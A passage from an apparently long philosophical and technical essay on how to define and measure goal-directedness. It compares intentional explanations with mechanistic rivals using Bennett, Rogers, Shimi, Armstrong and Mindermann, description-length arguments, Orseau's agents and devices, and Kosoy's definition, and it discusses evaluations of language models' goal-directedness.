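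A third objection is that we know too little about animals' nervous systems to be confident that no single mechanism controls a given range of behaviour. Bennett answers that the behaviour itself can make a single mechanism very unlikely. An animal that gets food by running, dodging, climbing, digging, swimming and keeping still uses many different muscles, and uses some of them in different ways. It also responds to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. This answer is reasonable because Bennett counts connections between inputs and outputs, not organs, so two mechanisms can share most of their matter. But it is only a judgement of probability, and such judgements can be wrong. In the Portia spider, one rule of thumb produced what looked like a series of separate decisions.

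Bennett himself raised the most serious difficulty. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. The ward system unites his hatreds, but it doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal could by accident contain many mechanisms that happen to get it food. It would meet the unity condition, but we couldn't use its digging and climbing to predict that it will swim for food.

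Bennett therefore also requires that there be some reason why the system contains many mechanisms that get G. Natural selection can be the reason, if the mechanisms survived because they brought the animal's ancestors food. So can a designer who included the mechanisms to get G, or learning, if the animal keeps the responses that work and drops those that fail.

This corrects a mistake in Bennett's *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), which described a lake whose behaviour tended to preserve the local wildlife. His only reason for denying that the lake had this goal was that a simple mechanistic pattern also covered its behaviour. Readers objected that this couldn't be the only problem, and he came to agree. Even without the simple pattern, we would need some reason to expect the lake to go on protecting its wildlife in new ways before we could say it had that goal.

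### Rivals that are too weak or too strong

Bennett compares the goal with a single stimulus-response rule, but other mechanistic explanations are possible. A lookup table lists the right output for every input or history. A design-level account describes the system's parts and what they do. A full physical simulation follows every particle. We can also compare a goal with random choice, which is a weaker alternative than any of these.

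How well each mechanistic explanation does depends on how we score it. The table below compares the thermostat with our invented animal. We assume that we have a long record of behaviour, that the intentional explanations fit it well, and that we attribute no goal if the two kinds of explanation tie.

| Rival | What we count | Thermostat | Food-seeking animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Errors | Goal | Goal |
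| One stimulus-response rule | Errors | No goal | Goal |
| Lookup table | Errors | No goal | No goal |
| Lookup table | Errors and length | Goal | Goal |
| Physical simulation | Errors | No goal | No goal |
| Physical simulation | Errors and length | Goal | Goal |

Only the stimulus-response rule distinguishes the animal from the thermostat. If we compare a utility function with random choice, anything that behaves regularly can look like an agent. If we compare it with a complete lookup table and count only errors, nothing looks like an agent, because the table makes no errors. If we also count the length of each explanation, the table does so badly that a utility function beats it even for the thermostat.

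A physical simulation has the same defect on a larger scale. Bennett imagines a physiologist with a superhuman ability to calculate, who knows almost exactly what state an animal's brain is in as a predator approaches. The physiologist predicts every limb movement. We know only that the animal wants to escape, so we predict that it will improve its chances somehow, perhaps by climbing a tree or lying still. If the physiologist is slightly imprecise, they predict that the animal will go roughly towards the tree and make roughly climbing movements, which leaves open whether it will hold on tightly enough to be safe. Bennett concludes that the two predictions serve different interests and that neither is better.

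That works only against an imperfect physiologist, because a perfect one could calculate whether the animal escapes. If we counted only errors, we would then have to deny goals to both animals and people. The opposite mistake is to attribute a goal whenever a physical account would be too much work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) attributes roughly this view to instrumentalists, who turn to intentional explanations when a system is too complex for a physical or design-level account. But it notes that researchers have explained goal-directed behaviour in bacteria and planaria (flatworms) without invoking intention or representation. A short mechanistic account can explain how a bacterium moves even though the bacterium contains a great many molecules.

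Okasha suggests a criterion between these extremes. An animal's behaviour is goal-directed if it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that no non-intentional explanation is feasible. He admits that this is vague, but the word "feasible" usefully excludes a simulation of every particle, which nobody could carry out, and keeps any rule that a biologist could discover and write down.

Design-level accounts need more care because they often mention purposes. If we describe part of a chess program as "the routine that finds winning moves", we have included the goal in the explanation we meant to compare it with. If we instead describe the routine as a series of operations on numbers, we have a legitimate mechanistic explanation, even if those operations amount to a search for winning moves. If we excluded that explanation, we would not be comparing the goal with its strongest alternative.

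A stimulus-response rule can also be too weak, because a mechanism may have internal states. For the animal with twelve clues and eight terrains, we could replace the 96 separate rules with twelve rules by which a clue switches on an internal state, and eight by which that state and the terrain together produce a movement. That makes 20 rules, one fewer than the 21 statements in the intentional account, and none of them mentions food. Bennett acknowledges that he leaves such states out of his account for simplicity, and that without them we would face an enormous clutter of input-output rules.

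The two explanations differ importantly in what they lead us to expect of a twenty-first rule, even if the internal state simply is the animal's belief that there is food ahead. If evolution or learning gave the animal the first twenty rules because they got it food, we should expect the next one to get it food too. The mechanistic explanation fits the old behaviour just as well, but by itself it gives us no reason to expect this. Bennett's extra requirement, which he introduced to deal with coincidences, therefore matters even more when we allow the mechanistic explanation to include internal states. To see the advantage of explaining the behaviour by a goal, we have to test both explanations on behaviour that we didn't use to write them.

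### A procedure for choosing a fair rival

The best rival is therefore the strongest mechanistic explanation that somebody could actually use. Laurent Orseau and colleagues consider a whole class of such mechanisms, which they call devices, instead of relying on one. If we have to find a rival by hand, we can proceed as follows:

1. **Choose a class of behaviour.** Bennett points out that we can interpret a single episode only by guessing what would happen on other occasions. Check that the goal really explains the class, which it failed to do for the vending machine.

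2. **Look for a stimulus that we have missed.** Bennett describes an animal that gives a certain call whenever it sees a dark patch in a clear sky. If dozens of other sights and sounds also prompt the call, we may conclude that it is warning its group about predators. But a faint smell or a high-pitched sound might have been present every time. Varying the animal's circumstances, as Bennett recommends, can help us find out.

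3. **Write the simplest mechanism that covers the class.** Allow it internal states and adjustable parameters, but don't describe any part of it by what that part is trying to achieve.

4. **Repair the rival before rejecting it.** Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives a leopard call wants the others to believe there is a leopard, or just to climb trees. If it also calls when they are already in trees, the simpler explanation seems to fail. But we can repair it by saying that the monkey wants them to be in trees, whether they have to climb or only stay put. Mechanistic explanations deserve the same treatment, as long as we count the cost of each repair.

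5. **Give both explanations the same information and score them in the same way.** If they tie, don't attribute the goal.

6. **Try the comparison on two easy cases.** A person looking for lunch should come out as having a goal, and a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl should not. If the person has no goal, the rival is too strong for the way we are scoring it. If the marble has one, the rival is too weak.

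## Judging accuracy, scope and cost of prediction

A fair comparison scores a goal-based explanation and its rival in the same way, but different scoring methods can favour different explanations. Morgan Rogers, a mathematician who set out to define goal-directedness by comparing explanations, judges an explanation by its accuracy, power and simplicity. Accuracy is how closely the explanation's predictions match the behaviour. Power is how much of the behaviour it predicts, and over what range of conditions. Simplicity is essentially description length, which has its own problems as a measure.

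### A wasp in a syrup trap

Rogers's test case in *Goal-directedness* is a wasp that flies into a trap full of sugar water. The wasp presumably wanted the sugar, but it did very badly.

Suppose a wasp has time for ten trips a day. A load from the flowers near its nest is worth 4 units of sugar, and one from fallen plums behind a hedge is worth 5. The wasp makes five trips to the flowers, then flies into a trap on the sixth and never gets out.

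One way to measure accuracy is to work out which behaviour the explanation predicts and how far the real behaviour departs from it. If f(e) is the behaviour that explanation e predicts, and o is the behaviour we observe, then

error(e) = d(f(e), o)

where d is some measure of distance. Here we can use the fraction of trips on which the predicted and actual destinations differ. A wasp that brought home as much sugar as possible would visit the plums ten times. Ours never goes there, so the error is 1, the worst possible.

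We can also treat the goal as a scoring rule and ask how well the behaviour does by it:

score(e) = (U(o) − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

where U is the utility function that e proposes, and U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest utilities that any behaviour could earn. The wasp brought home 20 units out of a possible 50, so it scores 0.4. This measure gives it credit for the flowers, which the distance ignored. Rescaling the utilities also meets a condition that Rogers suggests, which is that every goal should rate at least one behaviour at zero. Otherwise a goal that gave full marks to everything would always win.

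Unfortunately, as Rogers noticed, we get a better result by supposing that the wasp wants to be in the trap:

| Proposed goal | Best behaviour for that goal | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring home as much sugar as possible | Ten trips to the plums | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Spend as long as possible in the trap | Straight into the trap | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The choice of distance measure can also change the ranking. Rogers imagines two predictions of an agent's path. One is right except that it is always a step late, while the other is exactly right about half the time but occasionally far off. The second ranks higher if we count exact matches, but the first probably ranks higher if we measure the average gap between the predicted and actual positions.

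### How much an explanation predicts

An explanation can lack power because it predicts only some aspects of the behaviour. Rogers's example is a charged particle in a box with a vertical magnetic field. Gravity predicts how the particle moves up and down but tells us little about how it moves sideways. An explanation can also lack power because it works only under some conditions, as Newton's theory of gravity works only at low energies. We can measure this by averaging the score over the conditions c that might arise, weighted by how often they do:

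Q(e) = Σ P(c) · score(e, c)

Suppose a trap hangs in the garden one day in five. On the other days, a wasp makes ten trips to the flowers, brings home 40 units out of 50, and scores 0.8 on the sugar goal. Over all days, the sugar goal averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The goal of staying in the trap predicts nothing on days without a trap, so we score it 0 then, and it averages 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

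This solution is incomplete because we can patch the losing goal. If the wasp wants sugar on days without a trap and wants to be in the trap on days with one, the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, slightly better than for sugar alone. If we don't penalise patches, a patched goal can always beat a plain one that makes mistakes.

The average also depends on our listing the right conditions. Rogers points out that physicists have often discovered an unknown variable only because a good explanation failed. Observing past behaviour can't fully make up for conditions we have missed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour. They derive theoretical limits on how well an observer who has only watched the agent can predict its behaviour in a new environment.

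### Trying and failing

Both measures of accuracy assume that a system is good at getting what it wants. If a weak chess program loses four games out of five to a stronger opponent, its results score 0.2 on the goal of winning and 0.8 on the goal of losing. Shimi makes the same objection in *Focus*. People take the Go program AlphaGo's wins as evidence that it wants to win. It would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would still be trying to win.

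Part of the difficulty in judging a chess player's goal comes from looking only at results. A player who wanted to lose would give away the queen and leave the king exposed, while a weak player protects the queen and loses anyway. The goal of winning therefore explains a weak player's moves better than the goal of losing does. But this works only for players who make some sensible moves, and Shimi accepts that if someone plays badly enough, it is debatable whether they are trying to win.

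Shimi proposes measuring a system's "focus" on a goal instead of its success. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy to earn more reward:

1. Give a reward of 1 for states in which the goal is achieved and 0 for all others.
2. Train programs on this reward, and collect their policies at every stage of training, from beginner to expert.
3. Find the distance between the system's policy and the nearest policy in the collection. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

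A weak player can then be fully focused on winning, because it plays like a half-trained program. But if training can start from any policy and last for no time at all, the collection contains every policy, and every policy is fully focused on every goal. Shimi first suggested requiring enough training to update the program's estimate of every state at least once. A reader objected in the comments that a Go program that had visited every position would be extremely capable, so the requirement would make focus depend on competence again. Shimi dropped the requirement and had no replacement for it.

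### Adding beliefs

Rogers still assumes that the system does its best, but adds limits on what it knows, what it believes and how well it reasons. The explanation then contains two models of the world, the observer's own and the one the observer attributes to the system. The observer uses the attributed model to predict what the system will try to do, and their own model to predict what will happen.

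We can suppose that the wasp knows only about the flowers until it smells the syrup on its sixth trip. It expects syrup to be worth more than a load from the flowers, and it falsely believes that it can fly out again. Given those beliefs, its best plan is to visit the flowers five times and then the trap. Because the wasp can't leave, we predict that it will stay there. The error falls from 1 to 0, and the same explanation correctly predicts ten trips to the flowers on days without a trap. Adding similar beliefs helps less if we suppose that the wasp's goal is to be in the trap, because a wasp that didn't yet know about the trap could spend its first five trips anywhere.

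Limited knowledge can also explain why a system leaves something good alone. In another of Rogers's examples, an animal can't tell sweet berries, worth +2, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If a fraction q of the plants are poisonous, a berry's expected value to the animal is

−100q + 2(1 − q)

which is negative whenever q is more than 1/51. The animal sensibly avoids all the berries, though an observer who can tell them apart might conclude that it doesn't like sweet things.

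Rogers also imagines a mediocre chess program, Shallow Green, that has memorized some winning endgames but treats its two knights as different pieces. If it reaches a memorized position with the wrong knight on the board, it doesn't recognize the position and may lose. We could explain some of its defeats by assuming it makes random errors, but that assumption wouldn't let us predict which positions it is likely to lose.

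People seem to reason in this way about one another's mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) compared people's guesses about an agent's goals with the output of several computer models. One of the tasks was a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. A model that allowed for mistakes in planning as well as in action matched people's average guesses better than one that treated every mistake as random noise. This doesn't show that people's guesses are correct.

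### How beliefs bring triviality back

If we can choose a system's beliefs freely, we can again explain any behaviour. Suppose the light-sensor box, whose policy we chose by tossing coins, wants sugar. At every point, it believes that the output its policy prescribes will bring sugar and that the other output won't. The box is now a perfect sugar-seeker, but we have only moved the table of ones and zeros from the utility function into the beliefs.

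In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers conjectures that we can fit a system's behaviour as closely as we like by making any one of four things complicated enough, while keeping the other three as simple as possible: its goal, its model of the world, the limits on its knowledge, and the limits on its reasoning. Shah's argument covers the goal, but Rogers hasn't proved the conjecture for models of the world or for limits on knowledge.

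In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person's rationality and biases as a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because p can ignore the reward and always return π. They also show that if a planner and a reward function produce a policy, their negatives produce the same one. For example, a wasp that loves sugar and pursues it behaves exactly like a wasp that hates sugar and always does the opposite of what it wants, so we cannot tell which it is by observing its behaviour.

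Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original and the planner that ignores its reward is among the simplest. They conclude that we need assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that we can't get from observation alone.

This matters less if we only want to know whether a system has a goal. A planner that ignores the reward is really just a mechanism, and the box's table of beliefs is a worse explanation than the mechanism it copies, just as a trivial utility function is. But the comparative criterion can't distinguish the sugar-lover from the sugar-hater. If one explains the behaviour better than the best mechanistic explanation, the other probably does too. So we may have good reason to say that a system has a goal without being able to say which one.

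We can make progress by finding evidence about the system's beliefs that doesn't come from the behaviour we want to explain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and warns that our attributions of beliefs and desires are very underdetermined if we observe only the actions. Dennett relied on what the system has been exposed to, and if the system is artificial, we can also examine its internals.

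In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, could move one step at a time through a grid with walls to a goal square. They trained small classifiers to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes.

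Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from a bad map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But some of the agreement between the moves and the maps is probably luck. If the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so some bad moves will look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal on each map, the maps accounted for more of the moves, but this may partly be because each move then had more ways to count as optimal.

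In another test, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs. It may have falsely believed that it needed the key, or wanted keys for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. All three explanations fit the runs, and attributing beliefs is risky when several explanations fit the same behaviour.

### Measuring ability first

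Another approach is to measure what a system can do, and then ask how fully it uses that ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the average for random choice, and R_c is the best average that a system with the same abilities could achieve. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, however limited they are.

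Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm. Model A measures blocks well enough that it could average 17 cm, while model B could average only 16 cm. If both actually average 16 cm, A scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5 and B scores (16 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 1.

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues split the task into parts. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block. Each measurement was imprecise, but the model could take any number of them. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it had estimated to be tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks between two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers despite distracting messages and actions that sometimes went wrong.

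They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, all of them now well behind the best. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. The models came out in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell well short of what it was capable of.

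This gap may instead arise because combining the parts of a task is itself an ability, in which case Everitt and colleagues set R_c too high. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, concludes that skill at the parts of a task doesn't reliably combine into success at the whole. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right approach, and that the length of the larger tasks doesn't explain the drop. Their case is strongest for the missing measurements, because a model that can measure a block five times as a separate task doesn't need a new skill to do so before building a tower.

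But a low score might also reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal very well.

Calculating the score also requires assuming the goal. A simple program that measures every block once and stacks the two tallest would get a fairly good score, even though a short mechanistic rule explains everything it does. So we still need to compare the goal-based explanation with a mechanistic one. The method can make that comparison fairer, though, because it gives us a reason to expect 16 cm from model B, so we don't have to count a tower shorter than the best possible one as evidence against the goal.

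### Cheap predictions and short descriptions

Nothing so far accounts for how much work a prediction takes. Fernandez uses "best" model in two senses, the one that takes the least effort to predict with and the one that gives the shortest program, and these can be different models.

For our chess program, the source code gives a shorter description than the goal of winning does. But suppose the program does 100 million arithmetic steps to choose each move. A person doing one step per second without a break would need just over three years to predict one move from the code. The same person could pick out the eight most likely moves in a few minutes by assuming that the program's goal is to win. A computer that does a billion steps per second could run the code in a tenth of a second, so an observer with that computer and the code would gain little from assuming the goal.

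The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose a program plays endgames from a table that lists the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. We could replace this table with a short program whose goal is to win and which searches every possible continuation to the end. The goal gives the shorter description, but looking up a move in the table is much quicker.

Rogers ignores how much computation an explanation takes for now, expecting the difference between explanations by goals and explanations by algorithms to be about the same in every case. The chess program makes this doubtful, at least for a person without a computer. Rogers also accepts that if we ignore computation, the Standard Model of particle physics counts as a very good explanation of almost any behaviour. If we do count computation, we have to decide how many errors we would accept to save an hour, which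 depends on what we want the prediction for.

### Explanations that identify causes

For Rogers, an explanation doesn't have to describe what actually happens inside the system. On this view, if a simpler algorithm would make a robot behave the same way as its real one, the simpler algorithm is the better explanation. This is reasonable if we only want to predict the robot's behaviour, but people often also want to know what actually happens inside it.

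Rogers mentions Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny grains in water. A random walk, in which each step is independent of the last, describes this movement accurately. Einstein explained it by the water molecules that strike the grains. His explanation also gives us a reason to expect more movement when we heat the water, since the molecules then move faster. Rogers hasn't settled how to measure this advantage, or whether it is just another kind of power.

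A causal standard could distinguish between some explanations that predict the same behaviour. A wasp that loves sugar acts the same as one that hates sugar but has a reversed planner. But if each wasp's planner and reward function are separate parts, correcting the reversed planner will make the second wasp start to avoid sugar.

Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with their language model, replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different place. If the reconstructed map guides the model's moves, the replacement should change them. It did only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. The map therefore helps to predict the moves, but we don't yet know whether it produces them.

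Causal evidence usually requires access to a system's insides, so we can't demand it before attributing a goal to an animal we have only watched. A causal standard also doesn't automatically favour mechanisms over goals. If someone runs for a bus, and wouldn't have run without wanting to catch it, their goal is one of the causes of their running.

Which standard we should use therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation, as the chess program shows:

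| Purpose | Most important standard | Explanation to use |
|---|---|---|
| Guess its next move during a game | Cost of prediction | It wants to win |
| Reproduce its past games exactly | Accuracy, then length | Source code |
| Know roughly how it will play in unfamiliar positions | Scope | It wants to win |
| Decide whether a weak version is trying to win | Accuracy, given its abilities and beliefs | It wants to win but has certain limits |
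| Find and correct a fault in its play | Causes | Source code |

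## Judging simplicity by description length

The usual measure of an explanation's simplicity is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. So far we have made up these lengths, such as 2,000 bits for a planner. To measure them, we have to choose a programming language, and that choice can determine whether a system counts as having a goal.

### Kolmogorov complexity

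The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a language L is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x:

K_L(x) = min { length(p) : p outputs x }

A short program can output "01" repeated twenty-three times, and a program for a million repetitions is barely longer. A program that outputs the results of 10,000 coin tosses can rarely be much shorter than the results themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, and each outputs at most one string, so we can shorten fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits by more than 10 bits. *Goals and short descriptions* notes that most lookup tables are incompressible too. For a policy π, K(π) is the length of the shortest program that takes any history and returns the system's output.

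No general method can calculate K. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run forever, but we cannot prove that they do. Any known program therefore gives only an upper limit on K.

### Changing the language

Suppose we know the shortest program for x in language B but want one in language A. We can write an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B, and put it in front of the program we have. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every x

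K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the same kind of limit, so the lengths of the shortest programs for x in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. This result is called the invariance theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be as large as we like. We could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for our favourite explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. They mention that nobody has settled what makes a language "reasonable".

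Even ordinary-looking languages can disagree about which of two explanations is simpler. Rogers imagines explanations that predict a number from a parameter p. One language has the basic operations M (multiply by 8) and N (multiply by 3). Another has N but not M, and offers m (multiply by 2) instead. We measure complexity by counting operations:

| Explanation | Prediction | Language with M and N | Language with m and N |
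|---|---|---|---|
| M(p) | 8p | 1 | 3 |
| N(N(p)) | 9p | 2 | 2 |

Whether multiplying by 8 is simpler than multiplying by 9 depends on which language we use. These small languages don't obey the invariance theorem. If we apply M to p a hundred times, the count is 100 in one language and 300 in the other, and the gap grows with each further use of M. A general-purpose language would let us define M once, as three uses of m, and then refer to it by name, so the definition would add to the description's length only once.

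Rogers is not surprised that the best explanation depends on our vocabulary, since people sometimes explain an unfamiliar device as magic when they have no words for its parts. But Rogers also thinks it would be strange if an arbitrary choice of language determined whether behaviour is goal-directed.

### Turning goals into mechanisms and back

Description length has a deeper problem than the choice of language. Let K_goal(π) be the number of bits in the shortest goal and beliefs from which a given planner produces the policy π. For now, we don't count the bits needed to describe the planner. Let K_mech(π) be the length of the shortest program of any kind that produces π, which is K(π).

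A planner is itself a program. If we attach it to the goal and beliefs, we get a program that turns inputs into outputs, which is a mechanism like any other. So

K_mech(π) ≤ K_goal(π) + c_planner

where c_planner is the planner's length. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, note this limit in their method for calculating the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device (their word for a mechanism). If we ignore computing time, the extra cost of describing an agent as a device is never more than the cost of the interpreter that runs it.

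We can also go the other way, by wrapping a program for π in a trivial utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces π. If our planner looks further ahead, we can stop all rewards after the first wrong action. The construction adds only a few lines, whatever π is, so for any deterministic policy

K_goal(π) ≤ K_mech(π) + c_wrapper

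where c_wrapper is the length of those lines. Together, the two limits give

−c_wrapper ≤ K_mech(π) − K_goal(π) ≤ c_planner

The description of a goal can be shorter than that of the best mechanism by at most the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour is, so the maximum is the same for a mouse and a chess grandmaster.

Even this comparison favours goals, because it leaves the planner out of the description length. If we include the planner, every intentional explanation is also a mechanistic one of exactly the same length. An intentional explanation can then never be shorter than the shortest mechanistic one, and since the test requires it to be shorter, nothing counts as having a goal.

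Our chess program only appears to conflict with this. The goal of winning described its moves in 72,900 fewer bits than a list did, even counting the bits for the planner, but the list was the only mechanism we compared it with. A program that calculates eight promising moves and then reads 3 bits to choose among them is also a mechanism, and it takes the same 127,100 bits as the goal.

### How the language picks the winner

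Suppose a robot fetches a ball. Stating its goal and beliefs takes 500 bits in each of three languages, and the planner again adds no bits to the intentional explanation. A mechanistic explanation can either list rules for the robot's movements or include its own planner.

| Language | Goal and beliefs | Movement rules | Planner, goal and beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special commands | 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | Goal wins by 1,000 bits |
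| Commands for common movements | 500 | 480 | 2,500 | Mechanism wins by 20 bits |
| A 10-bit command for planning | 500 | 1,500 | 510 | Goal wins by 10 bits |

The robot does the same thing in every row. Even the small margins matter. Orseau and colleagues use a prior, which gives each explanation a weight before we look at the evidence. In its basic form, that weight halves with each extra bit. A margin of 20 bits therefore means odds of about a million to one, and here those odds come entirely from the robotics commands that somebody put in the language.

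Fernandez recognized that the length of the shortest program depends on the language, but argued that this would make people disagree about how agent-like a system is by at most an additive constant. That is true, because if changing the language alters each length by at most c bits, it alters the difference between them by at most 2c. But the difference itself can't exceed a constant either, so the disagreement caused by the choice of language can be as large as the difference being measured.

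In most uses of the invariance theorem, the constant matters less as the data grow. If one theory compresses a long record by millions of bits more than another, an interpreter of a few thousand bits won't reverse the result. But watching our robot for longer doesn't make the constant matter less, because the mechanism that contains the planner also captures any regularity that the goal captures.

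Half of Fernandez's argument holds. If we include the planner in the description length, a trivial utility function can't give a shorter description than the best mechanism, whatever language we use. But neither can any other utility function, so we can't recognize the systems that do have goals by description length alone.

### Charging for computing time

The mechanism that contains a planner is short but may be slow. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 and which favours programs that are fast as well as short. Roughly speaking, it replaces length with

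cost = length + log₂(number of computing steps)

so that a program has to pay one more bit each time its running time doubles. A planner that checks every possible sequence of 500 yes-or-no choices takes at least 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which costs 500 bits. The goal's possible lead over the mechanism then grows with the amount of planning and is no longer a constant.

Comparing description lengths can separate the two kinds of explanation only if we penalise mechanistic explanations for planning time and don't penalise goal-based ones. If we penalise both, the planner adds the same penalty whether we call the explanation mechanistic or intentional. But Orseau and colleagues noticed that if we penalise only mechanistic explanations, everything may look like an agent.

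Suppose that a clock's program takes 200 bits and has run for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. As a mechanism, it scores 200 + 40 = 240 bits, because we add the base-2 logarithm of its running time. If it takes 30 bits to wrap the same program in a trivial utility function, which rewards the clock for doing whatever it does, that utility function scores only 230, because we don't count the program's running time. The utility function therefore appears to explain the clock better than the mechanism does. The same is true of any other program that runs for more than 2³⁰ steps, about a billion.

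Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by taking something away from agents. They give a utility function u of length ℓ(u) the prior weight

2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u))

which charges two bits for every bit of the utility function. The clock's trivial function now costs 460 bits and loses to the mechanism. The goal of fetching a ball would cost 1,000 bits, still less than the 1,500 bits of movement rules in the language without special commands. Short goals therefore survive, while long functions that copy a mechanism usually don't.

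The number 2 is only an example, and a different one would exclude a different set of goals. The correction also counts against systems that really do have complicated goals. A goal can win only if it beats the mechanism made from it and a planner, so we need

2ℓ(u) < ℓ(u) + c_planner + log₂(planning steps)

or ℓ(u) < c_planner + log₂(planning steps). With our 2,000-bit planner and a trillion steps, the limit is about 2,040 bits. A person who wants to raise three children well, finish a novel and keep in touch with old friends might need more than that, and we would have to conclude that they want nothing.

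### Limiting the explanations we allow

We can also avoid the problem by considering only a limited set of programs. Orseau and colleagues do this in their experiments with a simulated figure moving around a grid. They describe a device by a table that gives the figure's usual next move. That move depends only on the figure's last move and on which of six kinds of cell is in front of it, so the table has 24 entries. An agent has only four possible goals, each of which is to reach a balloon of a certain colour.

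Neither conversion works here, because a table with 24 entries is too small to hold a planner that finds routes across the whole grid, and none of the four goals can reproduce an arbitrary table. The difference between the two explanations can therefore keep growing as the figure moves.

But we have to choose which explanations to allow. Suppose the figure follows a memorized route that happens to pass near the red balloon. A table without memory might predict its moves badly, so the explanation that the figure wants the red balloon could win only because we left out the right mechanism. Checking the method on easy cases and adding devices with memory would both help to expose such gaps. If we keep adding more powerful devices, though, we eventually include one that can run a planner.

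### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, starts from the same difficulty but changes what we compare. Under her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The system's policy |
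| U | The utility function we attribute to the system |
| ζ | The beliefs we attribute to it, as probabilities of each input after each history |
| E_ζπ[U] | The expected utility of following π if those beliefs are right |
| π′ | Any policy we compare with π, including π itself |
| K(π′), K(U) | The lengths of the shortest programs for π′ and U |
| ζ₀ | The Solomonoff prior, a mixture of all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs |
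| D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀ |
| g | The score, in bits |

Kosoy takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system by the standard of U, then subtracts the bits needed to state U and the bits by which the beliefs ζ are unusual. The system's score is the highest result from any choice of U and ζ. A high score means that the goal is easy to state but no short program achieves it as well as the system does.

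A trivial utility function is one that only the system's own policy satisfies perfectly, so the shortest program that does as well has length K(π). But the function contains that policy, so K(U) is about the same, and subtracting it gives a score of roughly zero. Encoding the policy in the beliefs instead doesn't help, because the divergence would then be large.

The definition also distinguishes the wasp that loves sugar from the one that hates it but plans in reverse, because it always assumes that the system is trying to get more of U. If U rewards avoiding sugar, a very short program that keeps the wasp still does far better than a wasp that collects sugar all day, so the sugar-hating reading scores close to zero or below. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that this answer depends on an assumption about how the system plans. That is true, but most people would accept the assumption for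 wasps.

This measure is less suitable for a system that tries and fails. If a chess program wins no more often than random moves would, a very short program can do just as well, so the goal of winning gets no credit. That may be what Kosoy wants, since she calls the quantity intelligence, but we can't use it to determine whether a weak player is trying to win.

### Whether the same limit applies

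Kosoy at first objected that the planner would make a definition based only on program length useless. "The best policy for U and ζ" seems to describe a policy in little more than the bits needed for U and ζ, so g could never be much more than the length of a planner. She later withdrew this objection because no program can compute the best policy for beliefs as broad as the Solomonoff prior, so the phrase describes a policy without giving a program for it.

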